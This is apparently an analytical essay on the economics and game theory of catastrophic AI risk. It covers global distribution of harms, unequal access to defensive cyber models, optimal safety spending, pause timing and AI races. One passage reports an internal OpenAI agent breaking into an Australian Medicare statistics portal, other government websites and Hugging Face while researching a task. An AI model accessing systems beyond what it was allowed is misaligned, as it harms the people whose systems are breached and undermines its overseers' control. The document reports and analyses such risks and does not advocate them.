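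Nobody has yet used AI to cause a pandemic, but the concern is that a future system could help someone with little training do so. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) expect that AI able to match people at economically valuable work could give step-by-step help with designing, building and testing biological weapons. They also think governments and armed groups could use such weapons in wars, which are most common in Africa, Asia and the Middle East.

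### Famine after a nuclear war

AI could also make nuclear war more likely, for example if automated military systems made a mistake that set off rapid counterattacks. Smoke from burning cities could then block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, cites a 2022 study led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. Xia and her colleagues estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

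In the worst case, world calorie production from crops would fall by about 90% within three to four years, CBS News reported. Even a 7% fall in yields would be the largest since the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization began keeping records. The study projected the steepest crop losses at middle and high latitudes, where the United States and Russia grow grain for export. If those countries stopped exporting, people in countries that import much of their food, including many in Africa and the Middle East, could starve even if their own harvests did better.

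The size of the war therefore determines how unequal the harm would be. After a war between India and Pakistan, a country that exports grain could feed its people by keeping its harvest, while the 2 billion deaths would amount to a quarter of humanity. That is close to the table's case of 3% dying at home and 30% elsewhere, so the developer nation could have little reason of its own to prevent such a war. A war between the United States and Russia would destroy both countries' harvests, so an American government that cared only about Americans would still have a strong reason to avoid it.

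Researchers disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and the same review notes that Reisner and colleagues predicted less soot and milder effects. No nuclear famine has ever happened, so both results come from models, and AI's role in causing one is a further guess. The assumption that survivors keep their incomes is least believable here, because Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* describes up to 5 billion people on the brink of death.

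### Attacks on weakly defended systems

Abungu and colleagues argue that AI could find software flaws automatically and attack many systems at once, including those that run critical infrastructure. Attackers would be harder to trace, which could encourage more attacks, including some on countries with no part in a conflict. Poorer countries have fewer specialists to defend their systems, and they also depend on computers elsewhere. Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-center capacity, according to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*. An attack on data centers abroad could therefore cut off African users too.

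But rich countries run more of their hospitals, banks and power grids on networked computers, so they have more to lose. Abungu and colleagues cite no attack in which AI destroyed infrastructure in a poorer country. The distribution of harm across countries is therefore less certain for cyberattacks than for pandemics.

The best-documented recent case of an AI system crossing a border in this way happened in a rich country, and the damage was small. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to OpenAI's account, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent read parts of the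 portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or deleted data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed the public tip address of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first looked at the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. The Australian government heard about the breach twelve weeks after it happened.

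Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "unacceptable" and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was extremely concerned, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). Altman declined to attend a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6 and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who apologized (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, and had learned to give notice even with partial information.

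Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. The government is considering a rule requiring companies to report such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

Much of what is publicly known about the agent's actions comes from OpenAI, and the Australian government is still reviewing the breach. No one died, and the incident is weak evidence of how an attack on a power grid would go. But Australians were harmed during the development of a model that OpenAI had not released, and OpenAI, an American company, decided when to tell them. Americans were affected too, since OpenAI's agents had also hacked Hugging Face, a US technology company. In a survey in August,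 before the breach became public, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

### Who gets the strongest defenses

An AI that finds security flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so it matters who can use it first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find security flaws better than most people. Because it feared that criminals would misuse the model, it gave access only to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organizations. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The German agency had not been able to test the model, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it.

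Claudia Plattner, who heads the German agency, called the possible sale of such tools on the open market an urgent question for national and European security. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, objected to a private company controlling models with such wide effects. Banks and governments outside the United States asked for access, or at least for briefings on the flaws Anthropic had found.

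Diplomacy seems to have helped some countries get access. According to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*, three Japanese banks got access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, and OpenAI offered the European Union its latest model. In June Anthropic extended access to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* names 14 of the new countries. All but India are rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

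Later that month, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Mythos 5 and the less powerful Fable 5 for everyone who wasn't American, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Australia's security agencies had received access to the preview model only two weeks earlier. In Information Age's *Australia loses access to Anthropic’s most advanced AI*, the technology consultant Craig Thomler warned that countries without their own AI could become the "have nots" of the global economy.

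Two weeks after the order, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Security experts quoted in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* complained that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage.

Unequal access to defensive AI can also raise the risk the developer nation will accept. Suppose an AI-enabled attack would kill 30% of people everywhere, and defensive AI would cut that to 10% for those who have it. If only the developer nation has it, its cutoff rises from 16% to 49%, so it would accept a much higher chance of an attack that still kills 30% of people elsewhere. The planner's cutoff barely moves, from 20% to 21%, but would rise to about 61% if everyone had the defense.

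Some limits on access are reasonable because a model that finds software flaws for a hospital can also find them for a criminal. Anthropic said that Mythos had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Fixing these protects users in Malawi as well as in Ohio, but it does less for systems that a government built for itself. So far, the evidence shows unequal access but no deaths resulting from it.

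### Wars and repression abroad

Some harms might never reach the developer nation, so they would not affect its cutoff. Abungu and colleagues argue that highly capable AI would make existing problems in the Global South worse, and most of the problems they list would stay within those countries. For example, Africa had about 31 armed conflicts involving governments in 2020, and AI-controlled weapons could let small groups carry out large attacks and make leaders more willing to fight by putting fewer of their own soldiers at risk.

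One objection is that armed groups in poor countries will lack the skills and computing power to use such weapons. Abungu and colleagues reply that foreign governments already send drones and other weapons to warring sides in Sudan, and that smuggling and falling prices would spread the technology further. This reply is strong for drones, which are cheap, but weaker for systems that need a lot of computing power.

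They also expect rulers to use AI to watch, censor and threaten their opponents. Governments in Uganda and Zimbabwe have already drawn criticism for using AI to monitor journalists and activists. In many poorer countries, courts are open to corruption and privacy laws are weak or missing, so citizens would have little protection. The current surveillance is documented, but the claim that more capable AI would make dictatorships last longer is a forecast.

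The evidence for mass manipulation is weaker. Abungu and colleagues point to surveys in which people in Brazil, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did, and to lower levels of education. Neither finding shows that AI would manipulate people there more easily.

### Lasting dominance

AI might succeed technically and still give the developer nation lasting control of other countries, through military power or because their economies could not run without its systems. Those countries would lose and the developer nation might gain, so it could welcome an outcome that the planner would treat as a catastrophe. Fear of being dominated also gives rivals a motive to race.

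Suppose dominance immediately doubled consumption in the developer nation, with 10% growth afterwards, and permanently halved consumption elsewhere, with 2% growth afterwards. In the same model, welfare per person in the developer nation would be 345.8 units, compared with 341.7 if AI succeeded without dominance. Welfare per person elsewhere would be 225 units, compared with 287.5 without AI. The developer nation would go ahead however likely dominance was, but the planner would do so only if the chance of dominance were below about 24%. The halving is arbitrary, and the calculation leaves out the loss of self-government.

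Average citizens of the developer nation would gain only about 4 units each from dominance, so even a small concern for foreigners could outweigh that gain. They might also lose some of their own freedom if a few leaders or company owners controlled the systems that other countries depended on.

Abungu and colleagues also describe a cultural form of dominance. Developers train language models mostly on internet text, which overrepresents rich Western countries, and then adjust them using human judgments that carry their own cultural values. One study they cite found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than GPT-3, and attributed the change to this adjustment. Abungu and colleagues doubt that further training on local data would undo such values. The bias is documented in models that are now old, but the prediction that it would lastingly subordinate whole cultures is conjecture.

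Lasting dominance is conjecture too, but the June order showed that the developer nation's government can cut foreigners off from its companies' models. Phil Laufenberg, chief AI officer of La Trobe University in Melbourne, said after the order that a country's productivity will depend on access to such models, and that an adversary could exploit the power to shut them off within hours. The harm from a cut-off would depend on how much other countries rely on the models by then and whether they have alternatives.

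## How much safety each would pay for

A risk cutoff treats the risk as fixed, but governments and companies can lower the risk by paying for safety research or by waiting while researchers do it. The planner and the developer nation could have the same cutoff and still disagree about how much to spend or how long to wait. The developer nation pays for the research, but the research improves everyone's chance of survival, so a government that counts only its own citizens has reason to fund less than the planner would.

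### The rule for a public good

Population affects how much a decision-maker should spend on safety, even though it cancels out of the risk cutoff. A technique that keeps an AI system under human control costs the same whether it protects 340 million people or 8.3 billion. Economists call this kind of protection a public good, because protecting one person doesn't reduce the protection for anyone else, and nobody can stop others from benefiting.

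Someone buying a bicycle helmet compares its price with what it is worth to them. For a public good, the planner adds up what every beneficiary would pay and keeps spending until another dollar produces only a dollar of total benefit. A national government that follows the same rule but counts only its own citizens stops sooner, because it leaves out the benefits to everyone else.

A program that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4 trillion to today's 340 million Americans at $10 million a life, or about a tenth of a year's US GDP (roughly $32 trillion). If the value of a life is proportional to income, the program is worth about four times as much to the whole world, or $13 trillion, because world GDP is about four times US GDP at market exchange rates. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries raises the multiple to about seven. If every life is valued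 at $10 million, the multiple is 24 and the program is worth about $83 trillion.

If the program cost $1 trillion, the United States would gain by paying for all of it, and other countries would benefit for free. If it cost $5 trillion, a government that counted only the benefits to Americans would refuse to pay for it, even though the program would be worth at least $13 trillion to the world. This happens even when the value of life is proportional to income and AI enriches every country at once, which gives the planner and the developer nation the same 4.9% cutoff.

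### What a selfish country would spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI. He asks how much Americans should spend each year to make it safer if they care only about people now alive.

Jones begins with Covid, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting back on work, travel and shopping, which cost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so he suggests a similar effort could be worthwhile. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount for Covid, and notes that the pandemic was relatively short.

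The value of a statistical life leads to a similar conclusion. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones argues that if the danger would come once in the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified. That is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, so the right amount also depends on how much the spending would reduce it.

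Nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk, so Jones assumes a relationship. In his baseline, the risk of extinction is 1% and arrives after ten years. Half of that risk remains however much is spent, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Gamma is 2. He values a life at about 180 times yearly consumption per person, and he now puts that consumption at $56,000, up from $40,000 in his earlier paper.

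With these inputs, Jones finds the country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The recommended spending falls to 8.3% if the risk starts at 0.5%, and to 7.2% if a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the avoidable risk. It rises to 29.5% if the country gives future generations as much weight as one more population the size of today's.

He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

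These percentages, from a March 2025 draft, look too high given the draft's own inputs. For someone who consumes $56,000 a year, spending 15.8% of it on safety for ten years would cost about $88,000. That would lower their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one year's.

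If all ten years are counted, the country in Jones's baseline should spend nothing, because spending a year's GDP would reduce risk by an amount worth less than half of what was spent. A rough recalculation suggests that some spending would be worthwhile in only about one simulation in six, compared with two in three in the draft. But if the initial risk is 10%, the upper end of the median estimates of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers, optimal spending in the corrected model is 15.8% of GDP a year. Large spending is therefore still justified for someone who puts the risk that high, but not for someone who puts it at 1% and shares Jones's guess about how much spending reduces risk.

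### What the planner would add

The next table compares the developer nation with the planner, based on new calculations that use Jones's formula and include all ten years of costs. The calculations assume that the world economy is four times the size of the American one, that every country values life at the same multiple of its income, and that under the planner every country pays the same share of its GDP. In every row, spending can remove at most half of the risk.

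| Initial risk | Share of avoidable risk that a year of US GDP removes | Developer nation spends each year | Risk left | Planner spends each year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Half | 15.8% of US GDP | 6.7% | 9.5% of world GDP | 5.4% |
| 10% | A fifth | 7.2% of US GDP | 9.3% | 15.3% of world GDP | 6.3% |
| 10% | A tenth | Nothing | 10% | 14.8% of world GDP | 7.7% |
| 5% | Half | 8.3% of US GDP | 3.9% | 7.2% of world GDP | 2.8% |
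| 1% | Half | Nothing | 1% | 1.8% of world GDP | 0.8% |

In the first row, the planner spends about 2.4 times as much money as the developer nation, but the developer nation still achieves about 70% of the planner's reduction in risk, because each further reduction costs more. A planner who valued every life at $10 million would spend 15.5% of world GDP but bring the risk down only a little further, to 5.1%.

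This supports the claim that a country acting only in its own interest would pay for most of the safety the world needs. Shulman and Thornley's argument about US spending to prevent catastrophes also supports it.

One reply is that the remaining gap is still very large, since the difference between 6.7% and 5.4% is about 110 million expected deaths worldwide. The table also shows that the claim fails when safety is expensive or the risk is low. If spending a year of US GDP removed only a tenth of the avoidable risk, the developer nation would buy no safety, while the planner would cut the risk from 10% to 7.7%. Nobody knows how effective safety spending is, so it is unclear which row is most accurate.

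Safety spending can be worthwhile without reducing the risk enough to justify going ahead. In the first row, the risk is still above 4.9% after the planner has paid for all the safety worth buying, so with gamma at 2, both the planner and the developer nation should hold back if they can.

Contributions from other countries would raise total safety spending by less than the amount contributed. In the first row, if foreign governments gave $1 trillion a year to American safety research, the United States would gain by cutting its own spending by about $750 billion, because much of the safety it wanted would already be paid for. A promise to match each additional American dollar would work better, because it would make safety cheaper for the United States, which decides how much to buy.

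### What the world spends now

Growiec and Prettner calculate that, with gamma at 1, a global planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to guarantee successful AI rather than face a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With gamma above 1, the planner would give up almost everything. The 87.5% sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because the economy would grow by 30% a year, returning people to today's consumption in about seven years.

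The high value they put on life matters less here than it did for their cutoffs, since Jones's ratio of 6 would lower the 87.5% only to about 80%. A more serious limitation is that the planner can't buy a guarantee of safety. The 87.5% is the most it would pay for one, and doesn't show how much safety research is worth buying.

Actual spending is tiny by comparison. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and that about 400 people worldwide were working in 2022 on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both figures are too old to describe 2026. A current total would also depend on what counts as safety work, since AI companies often do it alongside the research that makes models more capable. But even if spending had grown a hundredfold since 2020, to $5 billion a year, it would be less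 than 0.02% of US GDP.

Low spending doesn't prove that a country spends too little, but the public-good rule can be used to calculate how much a given amount of spending must reduce risk to be worthwhile, without relying on Jones's guess about effectiveness. Counting only Americans, $5 billion is well spent if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in 680,000. Spending 1% of US GDP, or $320 billion, would have to lower it by about one in 10,000. For the planner, with the value of life proportional to income, the required reductions are a quarter as large. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would probably expect a few billion dollars more to achieve the required reduction. It is harder to be confident that $320 billion would, because there may not be enough skilled researchers or good ideas to use it quickly.

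Companies have less reason than governments to pay for safety because they collect almost none of the value of the lives it saves. Jones describes the side effects of AI labs' decisions as huge and asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

### Paying with time

A country can also lower the risk by delaying AI, as in the timing models of Jones and Bostrom. The developer nation pays for safety research, but a delay makes people everywhere wait longer for higher incomes and better medicine. A planner therefore has to count what the world loses from a delay as well as what it gains.

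Suppose AI is ready today and carries a 4% risk of catastrophe. With gamma at 2, the developer nation gains from a one-year delay if it cuts the risk by at least 0.12 percentage points. In the two-country example with no diffusion lag, the planner would need a cut of 0.42 points, because people in the rest of the world give up more by waiting. A developer nation that considered only its own people could therefore wait longer than the planner would like.

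With a lag of 20 years, the planner would need a cut of only 0.17 points. If the value of life is also proportional to income, the planner would need a cut of about 0.02 points, so the developer nation would move too fast.

Waiting can also increase the danger. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online summary of early work by Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes a "time of perils" in which people have the technology to destroy themselves but aren't yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Risk rises at first, then falls as people get richer. Faster growth increases risk in the short run but improves humanity's long-run chances because the dangerous period ends sooner. Even a short period of stagnation could do lasting harm. If risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research soon runs into diminishing returns, a catastrophe may be unavoidable.

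Aschenbrenner later developed the work with the economist Philip Trammell. Growiec and Prettner describe a 2025 version in which humanity survives only if the share of output that people consume falls towards zero fast enough, with the rest going to safety. Consumption could still rise, because output would be growing too.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the 2026 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work separates risk that grows with time from risk that grows with progress. For example, every month that a company runs a dangerous model gives the model another chance to escape control, while training a stronger model adds danger however long the training takes. Going half as fast doubles the months of exposure at each level of capability but doesn't change the danger of each advance. Slowing down therefore makes people safer only if someone uses the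 extra time to make the models safer.

One objection to the idea of growing out of danger is that it depends on the world choosing its safety spending well as it gets richer. Separate governments would each follow the national rule and spend less than a global planner would, so the dangerous period would last longer. A country that feared conquest might also keep building dangerous technology however rich it became.

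In Gan's own model, much depends on how productive safety research is. An AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. A regulator wants to promise that the monthly chance of catastrophe will not exceed a set limit, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival has less chance to catch up.

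The numbers come mostly from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that they are judgments rather than estimates. Development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The ceiling on risk is about 4.9% a month for three companies together. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so researchers would have to halve its danger nearly six times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them take at least 17 months, compared with a deadline of 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

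If safety research is a little more productive, at 69% or more of the assumed level, the company can keep both promises by spending the first 12 months entirely on safety and then resuming development. Computing power quadruples in a year in this scenario, so the company can then match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At 69%, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers would get no service until development finished, 30 months after the start, and would lose 13% of the value of the services they would otherwise have had over five years.

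The timing of a pause also matters. In a variant of the scenario, pausing for 12 months at the start and moving research computing to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Pausing later could help if stronger models make safety research more productive, but in Gan's scenario this changes the best date substantially only if much of the early knowledge would also become obsolete. If safety research became three times as productive and half of the early knowledge became obsolete, the best time to pause would be about nine months in, and the chance of catastrophe would be 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

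If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the share of computing power that goes to capability research would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points in the scenario, because the company would spend longer running each dangerous model. An early pause would still lower the chance by almost 5 points, since the company would return with more computing power and pass through the most dangerous stages faster. But that assumes that moving faster doesn't make each advance more dangerous. If it does, catching up after a pause could add risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn.

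Gan does not model the decision to go ahead with development, and a developer nation's cutoff for acceptable risk could rule out some of his policies. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the cheapest policy of this kind delays development for seven and a half months, and customers lose 4.1% of five years' services. It leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. With gamma at 2, average Americans would accept at most 4.9%, so they would reject this policy but accept the full 12-month version, which would leave a 2% chance.

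Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be valuable. A regulator who could rule out only the lowest productivities would have to plan for the policy under which customers lose 13% of their services. A regulator who knew that research was at least as productive as Gan assumes could keep the same promises with a loss of 4.1%. The evidence would also be a public good, since any country could use the findings once one country had paid for the tests.

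## When another country is also racing

Every cutoff so far is for a case where the danger disappears if the developer nation holds back. If a rival country is about to build the same system, a developer nation that holds back still faces the risk of catastrophe and also loses the advantage of going first. Its government may therefore accept a much higher risk than it would if no other country were racing.

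An extension of Jones's formula illustrates how a rival can raise the risk a country would accept. Suppose gamma is 2 and the developer nation's people are average Americans, who each have 325 units of welfare without AI and 341.7 if their own country builds it safely. A rival will build AI at a 10% risk of killing everyone unless the developer nation goes first. If the rival succeeds, faster growth reaches the developer nation ten years late, and its people have 336.2 units each. Holding back is then worth 90% of 336.2, or 302.6 units, while going first at the same 10% risk is worth 90% of 341.7, or 307.5. Both are worse than the 325 units they would have if neither country built AI, but the developer nation can't ensure that by itself.

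With a rival that is certain to build, the risk cutoff becomes

cutoff = 1 − (1 − rival's risk) × (welfare if the rival succeeds ÷ welfare if the developer nation succeeds)

In this example the cutoff is 11.4%, more than double the 4.9% that the developer nation would accept alone. If its government expected a rival's victory to permanently halve the nation's consumption and leave its people with 2% growth, welfare after losing would be 300 units and the cutoff would be 21%. The developer nation would then accept twice its rival's risk to avoid losing the race.

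The government also has to judge how likely the rival is to build. If the risk is 10% whichever country builds, the developer nation in the first example should go first when it thinks the rival is more than 78% likely to build. That threshold falls to 32% if it fears domination. A government that overestimates its rival's determination could start a race that neither country wanted.

These figures assume that the race ends when the first country builds AI, so the world runs the risk only once. If both countries build it and each system carries a separate 10% risk, the chance that both turn out safe is only 81%. The developer nation would then get 276.8 units by joining, even if it kept all the gains of going first, and 302.6 by staying out. Staying out would cut the total risk from 19% to 10%. Joining would be worthwhile only if the country feared domination, and even then it would give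 only slightly more than the 270 units it would get by losing.

A global planner could tell both countries to hold back, so the highest risk it would accept doesn't change when a rival appears. In the two-country example with no diffusion lag, that cutoff is 12.3%, so countries racing at a 10% risk make the same choice the planner would. With a ten-year lag and an income elasticity of 1.5, the cutoff is 4.9%, so racing at a 10% risk means taking about twice the risk the planner would accept.

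### How a shared disaster drops out of the decision

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025; current draft May 2026) models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the thinking people do. The first country to deploy pays a fixed cost and wins most or all of a prize if the AI is safe. If it isn't, both countries suffer the same ruin.

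leader's payoff = (chance of safety × leader's share of the prize) − (chance of ruin × cost of ruin) − cost of building

follower's payoff = (chance of safety × follower's share of the prize) − (chance of ruin × cost of ruin)

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country subtracts one line from the other to compare leading with following.

Suppose winning the race to AGI is worth 50, the follower gets nothing, and building AGI costs 10. Building it also carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe, in which each country would lose 500. The leader's expected payoff is 45 − 50 − 10 = −15, and the follower's is −50. Each country would rather lead than follow, although leading is worse than a world without AGI, which is worth zero. If the loss were 1,000 instead, the payoffs would be −65 and −100, and leading would still be better by 35.

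The next table applies Tan's formulas to these numbers.

| Cost of ruin to each country | Prize above which countries race | Prize at which the leader breaks even | Prize at which a planner would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11 | 67 | 122 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 122 | 233 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". It widens as the disaster gets worse, because only the break-even point moves. The planner's threshold is higher still because the planner counts both countries' losses. Even a leader that weighed its own expected losses in full would therefore deploy too early.

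In Tan's model, the two countries compete for a fixed prize, so the planner counts the prize once but the loss from a catastrophe for both countries. In Jones's model, each country's people gain separately, so a planner adds up the gains as well as the losses. The gap between the risks that Tan's leader and planner accept would be smaller if AI enriched both countries.

The cancellation requires that a country lose the same amount whichever side deploys, so it holds even if one country expects fewer deaths than the other. Tan uses this condition to distinguish the AGI race from a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a government that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more cautious.

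A country may also believe that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. The risk of disaster then no longer cancels out of its decision, and can push it towards racing. In the example, leading is worth an extra 25 (5% of 500) to a government that puts its own chance of safety at 90% and its rival's at 85%. That exceeds the cost of building, so the government would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of several heads of AI companies. By the same formula, a government that thought its rival more careful would have a reason to let the rival lead, though few governments are likely to think so.

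Tan concludes that a smaller AI disaster would not stop the race, since it would only raise the estimated damage from ruin. That may be too pessimistic, because such a disaster could also convince each government that the other was ready to stop. Tan expects reliable monitoring to help early on, because a leader that could see its rival was years behind could return to the break-even test and spend the time on safety. Near the end of the race, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a country that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

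### Whether both sides could stop

In Tan's model, countries choose between going first and going second. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which both can slow down. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk, and exactly one builds AGI. If either accelerates, both face the same expected harm. A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't becomes more likely to build AGI.

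If the extra chance of winning outweighs the expected harm from accelerating, each country should accelerate whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which promises of restraint are worth little. If the expected harm is larger, each country should keep to the baseline as long as the other does. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and others call it a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Restraint can last, but so can a race, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too.

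Jones's units give a sense of where the boundary might lie. Suppose a country that keeps to the baseline wins only 20% of the time against one that accelerates, and losing means halved consumption and 2% growth. Accelerating against a restrained rival is then worth 12.5 units, but the added risk of extinction outweighs that gain if it exceeds 3.75 percentage points. If losing means only a ten-year wait for faster growth, the threshold falls to half a percentage point. These thresholds apply only to the risk that accelerating adds, which could be much smaller than the total risk from AI.

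*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, frames the choice between racing and restraint in terms of total risk. It responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that AGI can't be deterred like nuclear weapons. In his view, a country can own a bomb without firing it, but building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country that held back would have no way to retaliate. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

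In the post's model, a country gains nothing if neither side builds, gains the prize if it alone builds safely, and suffers doom if the winner loses control. The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of doom exceeds

prize ÷ (prize + loss from doom)

The boundary is 50% only if doom is exactly as bad as victory is good. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. In Jones's model with gamma at 2, the loss from extinction is 19.5 times the gain from success, so the boundary is 4.9%. This equals the developer nation's risk cutoff without a rival, because a country would rather hold back if its rival did when the risk is above that cutoff, and would go ahead regardless when the risk is below it.

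The post's title is therefore too strong, because the race is still a prisoner's dilemma under its argument when the risk is low enough. The post's formula also assumes that the two sides value everything alike. A pause is stable only if the risk is above both countries' cutoffs. If both countries have the same utility function, a rival whose people consume 40% as much has a cutoff of 12.7%, so at a 10% risk the developer nation would pause and the rival wouldn't. If the value of life has an income elasticity between 1.0 and 1.5, the rival's cutoff is between 4.9% and 7.2%, and a pause could hold at that 10% risk. If both countries expected AI to halve mortality, their cutoffs could be near 30%, and both might then prefer racing to doing without AI.

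Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post also quotes, objects that being months behind could mean being behind permanently, so any treaty would collapse as soon as one side saw a chance to break out. The post replies that countries in a stag hunt have no wish to cheat once each is sure the other will cooperate, though it grants that this assurance is hard to reach. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that belief in a decisive military advantage, the usual motive for racing, is also a reason not to race, because racing for such an advantage makes a war between great powers more likely. It adds that a race could lead to loss of control of the AI and undermine liberal democracy.

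Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. If one country speeds up, its rival can punish it by speeding up in every later round. This threat works only while enough rounds remain, so it weakens as AGI gets closer. Suppose accelerating is worth a net 8 units in the round when AGI arrives, and countries fix their pace at the start. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the slower pace must bring 0.9 units more in ordinary benefits per round to keep a country from accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it must bring 8 units more. Faster development normally brings more benefits in the short run, so restraint would have to depend mostly on the threat of punishment.

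### Pausing out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find conditions under which each country would pause even if the other raced. The paper is a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

In their model, pausing means developing superintelligence with the greatest possible care, so one country still eventually builds it. A country that wins after pausing never causes a catastrophe, while one that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing one. They base that figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and it also determines how much speed a country gains by racing. A country scores 1 if it wins without a catastrophe and less if its rival does, down to zero if the winner takes everything. In a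 catastrophe, both countries lose C, measured against the value of a safe win.

The capability gap between the countries affects who is likely to win, and uncertainty about how to build superintelligence makes the outcome less predictable. The next table shows how large C must be for a country to pause, calculated with their formulas.

| Situation | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
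|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Evenly matched, winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Evenly matched, winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning at equal pace | Any | 1.4 |
| Laggard in the same race | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When two evenly matched countries compete for everything, both race if C is below 1.6, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, both pause if each trusts the other to pause, and race if not (Trust). Above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires a gap in capability. In the table's unequal race, it occurs when C is between 1.4 and 3.6. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because it has little chance otherwise.

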